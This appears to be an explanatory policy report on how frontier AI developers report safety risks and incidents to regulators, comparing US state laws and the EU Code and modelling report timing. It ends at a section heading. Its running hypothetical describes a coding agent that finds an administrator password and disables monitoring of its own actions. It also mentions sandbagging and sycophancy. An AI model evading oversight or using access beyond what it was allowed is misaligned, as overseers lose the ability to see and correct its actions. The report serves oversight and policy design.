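# Structure and timing of AI developers' periodic reports on safety risks and incidents

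## What developers report, to whom and under which rules

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, increasingly have to report to governments on the dangers of their models. Some reports are due on a schedule and describe current risks and safeguards, while others follow an accident or accompany the release of a new model. California has required such reports since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes related duties, and a code of practice specifies the documents expected from companies that sign it.

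Governments rely on self-reports mainly because developers have the evidence. Their staff run the tests, keep the logs of what a model did and decide who may use it. Outsiders can examine a model once it is public, but companies use their strongest models internally first. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model only on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and older ones, including OpenAI's internal use of GPT-4 for roughly six months before launch. For GPT-5, it cites only the three weeks of access that METR, an outside evaluation group, had before release, so the internal period may well have been longer.

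Developers use the model internally during those weeks. Internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and staff may work with variants that lack the public product's safety filters. Some of the risks are therefore greatest before public release, when outsiders see least, and some models are never released to the public.

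Before the laws existed, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* a standing channel for developers to report this information to government, to one another and to independent experts. The ten authors came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind. They pointed out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology and financial regulators have privileged access to new products, while governments had nothing comparable for AI. The public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but these covered only tangible harms from systems already in use, not anticipated risks or near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

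The proposal called for developers to report, among other things, the results of risk assessments, incidents and near misses, and internal procedures that "were not effective or were not adopted". Legislators later required reporting on risk assessments fairly fully, on incidents and near misses narrowly, and on ineffective or unadopted procedures hardly at all. They also left out the proposal's main incentive, a reciprocity rule under which a developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own.

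### Three records of one episode

Those three kinds of information correspond to three records that a company can keep. A risk register is a maintained list of identified risks, each with its evidence, safeguards, remaining risk, owner and review date. An incident log is the running internal record of safety events. A deviation report records that the company did not do what its own safety framework or procedure required, with the cause and the correction. (The safety framework is the developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks.)

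A hypothetical developer uses an unreleased model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs on the company's servers with little supervision. One entry in the company's risk register covers the possibility that the agent switches off the monitoring of its own actions. The evidence is that the agent tried to do this in 3 of 1,000 test runs. As safeguards, the agent has no password for the monitoring system, and a second program flags any attempt to switch it off. The company rates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, as low. The head of infrastructure security owns the entry and will review it on 1 June.

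On 9 April the agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and stops the monitoring on one server for forty minutes, apparently to make a slow job run faster. Nothing leaves the company and nobody is hurt, so the event goes in the incident log as a near miss, with the time, the sequence of events and the response.

The second program did flag the attempt. The company promises in its framework that an engineer will look at every flag within a day, but the engineer on duty had changed teams and nobody opened this one until 14 April. The deviation report states the rule, the five-day delay, the reason for it and the fix, which is to put a second engineer on the rota.

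The records overlap, but none can replace another. If the flag had been a false alarm, there would have been no incident, but the five days of silence would still have been a deviation. An agent can also do damage while everybody follows the framework, in which case the framework needs revising. The April incident also shows that the register entry is wrong, because the agent was able to get a password. A regulator that received only the uncorrected register would read that the risk was low.

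### Who falls under the laws

California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The number comes from President Biden's executive order on AI, which used it as an initial reporting threshold, as Kolt and colleagues describe. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing power. The laws don't cover companies that only use, host or build on other people's models.

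A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents. Only large ones must also publish a safety framework and submit regular summaries of the risks from internal use. California's bill first set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and its sponsors raised it in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Because the definition depends on revenue, a well-funded young company with little revenue could train a model above the computing threshold and use it internally for a year without having to submit a periodic report.

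The risk that the reports are about is also a defined term. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
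- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage. Because the definition requires a "single incident", a model that helped with a million small frauds worth $2 billion in total would not obviously meet it.

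### The four regimes

**California.** SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the narrower successor to a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It applies to every developer above the thresholds. Developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Under the final text, the state receives confidential summaries of developers' assessments of risk from internal use. An earlier draft would have made the assessments public.

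**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a replacement that closely follows the wording of California's law on 27 March 2026. Developers report to the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The state opened its portal for developers on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The law applies from 1 January 2027 to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever the company is based. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has two provisions that California's law lacks. It bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure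 statement that names their owners and contact persons, and it gives DIGIT broad power to write rules, including rules that add to what developers must report.

**Illinois.** Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, and it is binding from 1 January 2027. Developers report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and also send incident reports to the Attorney General. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit that neither of the other states requires. The later start for the framework probably matters little, since the same large companies already need one in California.

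**European Union.** Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, to assess and reduce those risks. Companies can show compliance by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and those that don't sign must show it another way. Signatories give the European AI Office a Model Report, which covers how the company uses the model and expects it to be used, why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what security measures protect the model. They also report serious incidents, the EU counterpart of critical safety incidents. It is less clear than in the American laws whether these requirements cover models used only internally. Delaney and colleagues think they arguably do, because the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself,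 but the Act does not settle the question.

The state laws require a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk and then to do what it described, but they set no minimum standard for the description. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a reasonable argument for not writing test procedures into a statute. But without a minimum standard, two developers can both comply while reporting on very different amounts of work, because a developer that promises less has less to report.

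It is uncertain how long the state laws will last in their present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* names the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) treats the three state laws together as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. The laws also let each state designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent, so that developers can follow it instead.

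### From the records to the legal duties

The three states do not use the terms "risk register", "incident log" or "deviation report" in the duties they impose. A developer may keep all three records, and a careful one will, but its duties to the state are narrower.

The nearest equivalents to a risk register are two summaries. A large developer publishes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model, and sends the state a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use. Neither summary has to list every known risk with an owner and a review date. The safety framework does not provide this list either, because it describes how the developer assesses risks rather than its current findings. The EU's Model Report is closer to a register because the company has to justify in detail why it accepts the risks it found.

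The state sees only the incident log entries that meet the legal definition of a critical safety incident. For each one, the company uses California's reporting form to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. Most parts of the definition require actual harm, so the hypothetical agent's forty minutes without monitoring would probably stay in the company's own log.

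The deviation report has the weakest legal counterpart. In California and New York, a large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false statements about its compliance. A breach can lead to a penalty, but neither state requires the developer to report it. The five days in which nobody opened the flag could therefore violate the law without the developer having to tell the state. Illinois goes further from 2028, when the outside auditor, rather than the developer, must describe and explain each year any "material deviations" from the statutory requirements, which include the requirement to follow the framework.

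The reports also differ in when they are due. A *periodic* report is due at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An *event-triggered* report is due within a set time after an event, such as an incident. A *release-time* report is due when the developer makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. The main reports under the state laws are classified as follows.

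| Report | Timing | Who owes it | Who receives it | Nearest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Release-time | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | The public | Risk register |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Periodic | Large frontier developers | State office, in confidence | Risk register |
| Critical safety incident report | Event-triggered | All frontier developers | State office, in confidence; in Illinois also the Attorney General | Incident log |
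| Independent audit report (Illinois, from 2028) | Periodic | Large frontier developers, through an outside auditor | The public, the state agency and the Attorney General, with redactions | Deviation report |

The EU's Model Report belongs to a particular model and not to a quarter of the year, and its serious incident reports are event-triggered.

The timing matters most for internal use. The state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. A developer can therefore use a new model internally for as long as it likes without owing a transparency report. Its framework must cover how it reviews the risks before extensive internal use, but it need not tell anyone at that point. Only the periodic summary, due every three months by default, covers this period. Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before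 Anthropic announced it. A model on that timetable could enter internal use the day after one summary and reach its first customers well before the next.

Delaney and colleagues propose closing this gap with an event-triggered report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use. The quarterly report would then be a backstop for cases where many small changes add up to a large one. They present this as good practice beyond the legal minimum, and none of the three states requires it.

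## How reporting schedules work

A schedule for periodic reports must set two lengths of time. The interval is the time from the end of one reporting period to the end of the next, and the filing lag is the time the company then has to deliver its report. California's law sets a default interval but no filing lag. New York's law sets the same default interval, and the state's regulator has added a filing lag. The two states also differ on who may change the schedule.

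### Who sets the quarterly deadline

California's clause, which Cal OES reproduces on its reporting page, requires a large frontier developer to send its summary of internal-use risk "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". The developer chooses any other schedule itself and tells the state in writing, without needing the state's consent. A company could therefore choose to report twice a year, and the state could object only by arguing that this schedule was not "reasonable", which the clause does not define.

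The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses most of that sentence but changes the end, so that a developer can only request another schedule and DIGIT, the office that receives the reports, has to agree. The same company could therefore report to New York every three months and to California every six. This would save it little work, since it would still have to write the New York summaries, but California would see the summaries written between its own reports only if DIGIT chose to share them.

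Neither clause defines when a summary is late. New York's regulator has issued guidance that the summary is due within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter, according to a compliance guide in the National Law Review. The first quarter that falls wholly under the law ends on 31 March 2027, so its summary is due by 30 April.

Both states set a deadline for the summary but not for the underlying assessment. Each developer decides in its own safety framework how often to assess the risk from internal use, so an on-time summary may describe tests that are months old. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a company that made none during a quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. That argument would be risky for a company whose framework promises regular assessments, but not for one whose framework is vague about timing.

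Federal legislation might add another deadline instead of replacing these. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) describes a bill that would make large developers report catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, to a federal Under Secretary. New York lets developers follow a federal rule in place of its own only for incident reports, so the quarterly summaries would continue unless Congress overrode the state laws.

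### Yearly and six-monthly schedules

Large developers in California and New York must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change, so a company can follow a new rule for up to a month before publishing it. The framework must also explain how the developer decides whether a modified model is different enough to need a new transparency report, so developers set their own criteria for when that report is due.

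Developers must renew New York's disclosure statement on ownership every two years, when ownership of the model changes hands, or when the information in it changes materially, whichever comes first. A developer that gains a new major owner therefore has to renew the statement before the two years are up, but it can wait until the end of the quarter to report that it has started using a much more dangerous model internally.

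Measure 7.6 of the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to update a Model Report when they have reason to believe that their justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. They must also update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The six-month rule therefore does not cover models that a company only uses internally.

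Anthropic also has a voluntary schedule. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and provides for a public Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic has published a separate risk update for one model, Mythos Preview. Delaney and colleagues cite this update alongside the general report of February 2026.

| Document | Regular interval | What can change the timing |
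|---|---|---|
| California summary of internal-use risk | Three months | The developer can specify another reasonable schedule |
| New York summary of internal-use risk | Three months, filed within 30 days of quarter-end | The developer can request another schedule, and DIGIT must agree |
| Safety framework in both states | Review at least yearly | A material change starts a 30-day publication deadline |
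| New York disclosure statement | Two years | A change of ownership or of other material information |
| EU Model Report for the most capable marketed models | Six months | A weakened justification brings it forward; an unchanged model is exempt |

### How old the information gets

Suppose that a summary describes a company's models as they stood on the last day of the quarter, and that the company files it 30 days later. The information is already 30 days old when it arrives. It then remains the newest that the regulator has until the next summary comes in, one full interval later. For an interval *I* and a filing lag *L*:

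- maximum age = *I* + *L*
- average age = *I*/2 + *L*

The age of the regulator's latest information rises steadily from *L*, the reporting lag, to *I* + *L*, where *I* is the interval between reports, then drops back to *L* when the next report arrives. The average age is therefore *L* + *I*/2. With a 92-day quarter and New York's 30-day lag, the maximum is 122 days and the average is 76. On 30 October, just before the third-quarter summary arrives, the regulator's latest summary describes the situation on 30 June.

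How long a change can go unreported depends on when in the quarter it happens. A model that enters internal use on the first day of a quarter does not appear in a summary for about four months, while one that enters on the last day appears after 30 days.

| Schedule | Age on arrival | Average age | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly (92 days), 30-day lag | 30 days | 76 days | 122 days |
| Quarterly (92 days), 14-day lag | 14 days | 60 days | 106 days |
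| Monthly (30 days), 30-day lag | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days |
| Six-monthly (183 days), 30-day lag | 30 days | about 122 days | 213 days |

Shortening the lag by a day lowers the average age by a full day, twice as much as shortening the interval between reports by a day, and it requires no extra reports. Moving from quarterly to monthly reports lowers the average age more in total, because the interval is much longer than the lag, but the company then has to write twelve reports a year instead of four.

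These figures assume that the company updates its evidence at the end of the quarter. If the main tests took place 40 days earlier, their results are up to 162 days old before newer ones replace them, and 116 days old on average.

How much four months matters depends on how fast models improve. If some measure of capability doubles every *D* days, the successor to a model described *A* days ago scores 2^(*A*/*D*) times as high. If capability doubles every four months, the New York schedule would leave the regulator behind by a factor of about 1.5 on average and 2 at worst. If it doubles every seven months, the factors would be about 1.3 and 1.5. These doubling times are assumptions, and a single measure of capability hides large differences between skills such as writing code and planning a cyberattack.

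Assuming a steady growth rate also understates the problem, because capabilities can jump when a company replaces one model with another. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points to the evidence that Anthropic released on Mythos Preview. The company disclosed a significant leap in the model's cyber capabilities, and its staff reported becoming four times as productive on average when they used it, though that figure is the company's own. If a regulator's latest summary predates a jump of that size, it describes a different model from the one the company now uses.

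### Reporting when something changes

The event-triggered report that Delaney and colleagues propose for riskier internal models relies on the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To decide when a report is due, the developer asks three questions:

1. Is the system in scope? It is if it poses a higher risk than any system that the developer has released to the public.
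2. Has something invalidated the previous safety case? If so, the developer sends an update within 14 days.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer sends a quarterly report, even if little has changed.

A system can come into scope because it is more capable than the public models or because it has fewer safeguards, like the "helpful-only" versions that companies train without the usual refusals. It can also come into scope because a new kind of training makes its aims harder to check, as with a model that reasons in strings of numbers instead of readable words. Fixing a bug, editing the standing instructions or adding a single tool does not bring a system into scope.

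For the second question, the developer considers whether the system's ability, inclination or opportunity to do harm has increased since the last report. An increase in any of these calls for an update, as does a serious incident that nobody foresaw. The update has to be comprehensive unless only part of the argument has failed, in which case the developer can limit it to that part. The deadline is 14 days in either case. A developer with no safety case has to write one.

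In the previous section's hypothetical, the company's argument for rating the risk as low no longer held once the coding agent had found a password. The company noticed this on 14 April. A targeted update would be due by 28 April, counting from that day, whereas the corrected assessment would be due on 30 July under New York's quarterly schedule.

The third question is a fallback for gradual change, which is common because internal models go through many short-lived variants. Delaney and colleagues count the three months from the last report of any kind, so an update in May would move the next routine report to August. New York's quarters follow the calendar, so an update does not move the next report.

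A reporting trigger also makes a period without reports informative. Under a purely quarterly rule, a regulator that receives no report in May can't tell whether anything changed that month. If developers reliably report major changes within 14 days, the absence of a report is evidence that nothing major changed before the last two weeks. This inference depends on the developer's judgement, because the developer decides whether its safety case still holds.

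The scope test also has a weakness, because it compares an internal system with the riskiest model that the same developer has released. Once a company releases a dangerous model, later internal systems of similar danger may no longer need a full report. Delaney and colleagues reduce this problem by recommending at least a brief report on any model above the legal computing threshold. Their examples of what brings a system into scope also leave out changes in what a system has access to. If a company connected its public model to the servers used to train the next one, the connected model would be no more capable than the public version but would have far more opportunity to do harm.

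Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work, such as AI research, training-data generation or the maintenance of core infrastructure, whether or not the public can also use it. They suggest that developers report these models' scores on a few public benchmarks (standard tests) at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Their main examples are RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research engineering and software engineering respectively.

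They propose this schedule to limit the work, since such tests need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. A score is quicker to report than a revised safety case, and a regulator can compare it with the last one, but it covers much less. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest models may be close to the maximum on these tests, and a score that high will barely change however often a company reports it. A score also would not have shown that the agent had discovered a password.

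Both proposals leave the developer to decide what counts as "major" or "substantial", and a bill in New York would make that decision matter more. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes the bill, which two state legislators introduced at the end of October. It would require developers to report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours, and to report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated. It would cover frontier model developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, including well-funded companies whose revenue is too low for the present law.

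Seventy-two hours is enough time to tell a regulator that a riskier model is in use, but hardly enough to revise a safety case. A developer could therefore send a short notice by the 72-hour deadline and the revised safety case by the 14-day deadline.

### Claude Mythos Preview on three schedules

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it, from 24 February to 7 April 2026. If New York's law had been in force, the summary for the quarter ending 31 March would have been due by 30 April. The procedure proposed by Delaney and colleagues would have covered the model because it was more capable than anything Anthropic had released, and would have called for a new safety case within 14 days because of the model's cyber skills.

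| Rule | Report due | Time since internal use began | Relative to the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act 2.0 proposal (72 hours) | 27 February | 3 days | 39 days before |
| Safety case update (14 days) | 10 March | 14 days | 28 days before |
| New York quarterly summary | 30 April | 65 days | 23 days after |

The first row assumes that Anthropic would have recognised a significant increase in risk on the day internal use began. On the quarterly schedule, the state would have received the confidential summary more than three weeks after the public learned of the model.

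Under a quarterly schedule, the wait for a summary also depends on when internal use starts. If the same 42 days of internal use before the announcement had started on 1 April, Anthropic would have announced the model on 13 May. The summary would have been due on 30 July, 120 days after internal use began and 78 days after the announcement. The 14-day deadline would have fallen on 15 April.

California's law applied in the spring of 2026, but it sets no deadline for filing a summary after the period it covers, and developers can choose their own schedules. The summaries are also confidential, so an outsider cannot work out from the law when one had to include Mythos Preview.

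A report on 10 March would have contained less information than one at the end of April. It could have drawn on the tests that Anthropic ran before internal use began. According to Delaney and colleagues, the company carried out a 24-hour review that included checks for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do. But the report would have covered only two weeks of staff use, whereas a summary up to 31 March would have covered five. The early report would have been more useful for deciding whether to ask questions while the model was still internal, and the later one for judging how the safeguards had worked in practice.

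### The precedent of medicines

Drug regulators have combined the two kinds of deadline for decades. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to report a side effect within 15 days if it is both serious and unexpected, meaning that the product's labelling does not already list it. Whether or not it has sent any of these alerts, the company must also file periodic safety reports, quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that (21 CFR 314.80). Quarterly reports are due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, the same lag that New York's regulator chose for AI developers. Yearly reports are due within 60 days of the end of the reporting year.

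An alert describes a single case quickly, often before anyone knows whether the drug was the cause. In the periodic report, the company has to analyse the interval's alerts together, which can reveal a pattern that no single case would show. An AI developer could use its quarterly summary in the same way, to examine whether the safety case updates and incidents of the past three months had a common cause.

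After three years, drug reports become yearly. With a 60-day lag, the maximum age of their information rises to 425 days and the average to about 243. That is reasonable for most drugs because the compound stays the same, more people have taken it, and a common side effect will probably have appeared within three years. The 15-day alerts also continue.

AI models do not become better understood with age in the same way. A developer may retrain a model, connect it to new tools or give it more freedom, and each change makes earlier experience a weaker guide. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if users find better ways to direct it. More importantly, the state summaries cover a company's internal use as a whole. By the time one model is three years old, the company will be using newer ones, so if reports became less frequent as its first frontier model aged, they would do so while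 the risk was growing.

A better feature of the drug rule to copy is the FDA's power to bring back quarterly reports for an older product. The rule gives the approval of a major change as an example of when the FDA might do so. For AI, the reporting schedule could likewise run from the last significant change to the model, its tools or its access, instead of from its first use. The EU Code comes close to this by waiving the six-monthly update for a model that has not changed. Delaney and colleagues keep the three-month interval but allow shorter reports. If the risk has not materially changed, a routine report can largely reaffirm the old safety case and update figures such as the number of people with access. That seems safer for internal use, because someone must still check every three months whether anything has changed.

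### The cost of reporting more often

Most of the work behind a risk report is testing, which takes skilled staff away from other safety work. The tests include red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave or break through its safeguards, and uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Requiring new studies every month would probably make them worse. A small state office would also receive twelve reports a year from each company, most of them nearly identical and each containing sensitive information that somebody could steal.

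Developers can report frequently without running new studies for every report. Delaney and colleagues would let developers cite recent results that remain valid and report only on the riskiest of several similar models. They would reserve the most intensive testing for large increases in capability. Companies can automatically track many of the other indicators, such as security incidents and the share of computing power that internal models use.

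Of the three changes, shortening New York's 30-day lag would add the least work. Cutting it to 14 days would lower both the average and the maximum age of the information by 16 days without adding a report. An event trigger would add more work, but mainly in periods when a company had introduced something riskier. On the timetable of Mythos Preview, it would have made the information available 51 days earlier. Monthly reporting looks like the least worthwhile of the three, since a company would have to report even in months when nothing had happened.

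New York could try event-triggered reporting without passing a new law. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that DIGIT may issue regulations with "additional reporting or publication requirements". DIGIT could also agree to a trigger with a single developer, if the phrase "another reasonable schedule" covers schedules that depend on events. In California, a developer could propose the same arrangement by writing to the state.

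## What a periodic risk report contains

The quarterly reports that California and New York require are summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither state's statute sets a format, length or method. A developer does not have to name the models it assessed, give its test results or explain how it reached its conclusion. A two-page report stating that the company tested its internal models, found the risk low and has safeguards in place might satisfy the law, if all of it was true. Delaney and colleagues wrote their reporting guide largely because the laws leave developers so much discretion.

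### The European Model Report

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice have less freedom. Five of its measures set out the contents of a Model Report.

| Measure | What the company has to supply |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | How the model works, what it can do and tends to do, how the company trained it, and how people use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | A detailed justification for accepting the risks, the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, and how the company made the decision |
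| 7.3 Analysis and safeguards | Risk estimates, test results and methods, sample outputs, the safety measures and their limits, and all security measures |
| 7.4 Outside reports | Reports by external evaluators, or the reasons for having none |
| 7.5 Wider changes | Developments that alter the risks, such as new ways to improve capabilities or new evidence that a safeguard fails |

The most useful item may be the list of conditions that would invalidate the justification. Suppose a company writes in March that a model is acceptable because it cannot carry out a long cyberattack without human help. If the model carries one out unaided in a test in May, the company can't easily claim that its argument never depended on that point. A summary that gives only a conclusion commits the company to much less.

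A Model Report covers a single model, though, and some risks appear only when a company's models work together. If one internal model writes code and another reviews it, a weakness they share could let bad code through. Neither model's report is an obvious place to record that shared weakness.

### The risk register underneath

A company can keep a risk register, update the same entries throughout the year, and draw each report from them. If it writes each report from scratch instead, it will struggle to show what has changed since the last one.

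An entry starts with a scenario specific enough to test, such as "the coding agent switches off the monitoring of its own actions", rather than a broad topic like "loss of control". It then lists the models and uses it covers, the evidence and its date, and the safeguards with any evidence that they work. It needs separate ratings for the risk without safeguards and the residual risk with them, so that readers can see how much the safeguards reduce the risk. It also needs an owner, a review date, past ratings, and the assumptions that would change the rating if they proved false.

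Safety engineers have long kept a similar record, the hazard log. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a tool for tracking the hazards that an organisation must reduce, often with a linked system that assigns the work. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and the risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The risk owner decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. Risk owners in an AI company's register need the same authority, including the power to stop the system and not only to edit the entry.

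Feakins and colleagues describe a model that learns too much about weapons from training data that is too large for the developer to clean completely. The developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, and adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect. Training on human feedback can also make a model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with its users, so the safeguard creates a new risk that somebody has to accept or reduce. In a register, sycophancy would be a second entry linked to the weapons risk.

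A developer should open an entry as soon as someone identifies the hazard, which can be before the model exists. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for starting too late, when the model is ready and the developer tests it for problems. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not merely because test planes did not crash. If a developer is considering a training method that would make a model's reasoning harder to read, it should open the entry while it can still choose another method.

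The owner should rescore the entry whenever the evidence, the safeguards or the amount of use changes. A quarter without incidents is not enough reason to close it, since the safeguards may be the only reason there were none. A company could close the entry on the coding agent once it had retired the agent and removed all access to it, including access to the stored weights. It should reopen the entry, with its history attached, if a later model shows the same behaviour.

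When a rating changes, the report should make clear whether the risk itself has changed or only the company's knowledge of it. In August 2026, Anthropic corrected a rating because its knowledge had changed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company had disclosed that its classifiers for bioweapons content, programs that screen conversations, were off during those chats. The gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. The February risk was the same as before, but the company now knew about the gap. A register that overwrote the old rating would hide the error, which is a reason to keep both the original score and the date of the correction.

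### What the standards require

None of the main international standards or frameworks appears to prescribe a register for frontier risks, but several require or recommend records that a company could use to build one.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets up a management system for AI that an outside body can certify. It has to assess its AI risks at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, decide how to treat them, and keep records of the results. ISO/IEC 23894 gives non-binding guidance on applying the general process of ISO 31000 to AI. In that process, an organisation sets the scope and criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks, and records and reports the results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that both AI standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited purposes.

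The standards also define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A company could therefore follow ISO 31000 conscientiously and still rank a delayed product launch above a danger to the public in its risk register. Ziosi and colleagues prioritise the safety definition for frontier AI, and a government that wants comparable reports would have to do the same.

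The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. A company that follows it documents the likelihood and size of possible impacts, the residual risks and the risks that it can't measure. A risk register contains mostly the same information, but NIST does not prescribe a format. The framework also expects the company to specify why it is building the system and in what setting people will use it, which is hard for a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

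The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a risk management standard for the AI Act, but it supports the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems such as recruitment software. General-purpose models come under separate rules, for which the Code of Practice serves in place of a standard.

The OECD runs a reporting questionnaire for the Hiroshima Process, under which the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies describe in prose how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes companies' practices easier to compare. But a description of a company's process can stay accurate for a year while the risks change, so the questionnaire can't replace a list of current risks and ratings.

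### One entry over two quarters

The hypothetical coding agent from the first section shows how an entry changes. All values below are invented. The agent obtained a password on 9 April and stopped the monitoring on one server, and the company found out on 14 April.

| Field | At 31 March | At 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The agent switches off the monitoring of its own actions | Unchanged |
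| Use in the quarter | 20,000 tasks | 50,000 tasks |
| Evidence of behaviour | Attempts in 3 of 1,000 test runs | In addition, attempts in 12 of 400 runs with a password within reach, and one success in real use |
| Safeguards | No password; a second program flags attempts | No password, and none left in old files; a second program flags attempts; two engineers on the rota |
| Test of the safeguards | None | No success in 1,000 runs |
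| Risk without safeguards | Medium | High |
| Residual risk | Low | Medium |
| Main assumption | The agent cannot get a password | The agent cannot get a password, and an engineer reads every flag within a day |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure security | Unchanged |
| Next review | 1 June | 31 July |
| Rating history | Low since January | Raised to high on 14 April; lowered to medium on 12 June |

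The March evidence was weaker than it looked because the low risk rating depended on the agent not having a password, and nobody had tested whether it could find one. At 3 attempts per 1,000 tasks, the agent would make about 60 attempts in 20,000 tasks, so the company could not have rated the risk low on the agent's behaviour alone. When a password was within reach, the agent made attempts in 3% of runs, ten times the original rate.

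The June test is reassuring but not conclusive. If no failure occurs in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 1,000 runs without a failure, this limit is 0.3%, or up to 150 failures in 50,000 tasks. The owner therefore keeps the rating at medium until there is more evidence.

The rating history matters because a quarterly report gives the rating only on the reporting date. If the owner had lowered the rating to "low" in June, the entry would have read "low" on both reporting dates, and the state would have seen no change. A few lines in the second-quarter summary could prevent this by explaining that the risk rose because the agent obtained a password, fell after the company cleaned up its files, and remains above the March level because testing can't yet rule out a repeat.

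### Why likelihood times severity works badly

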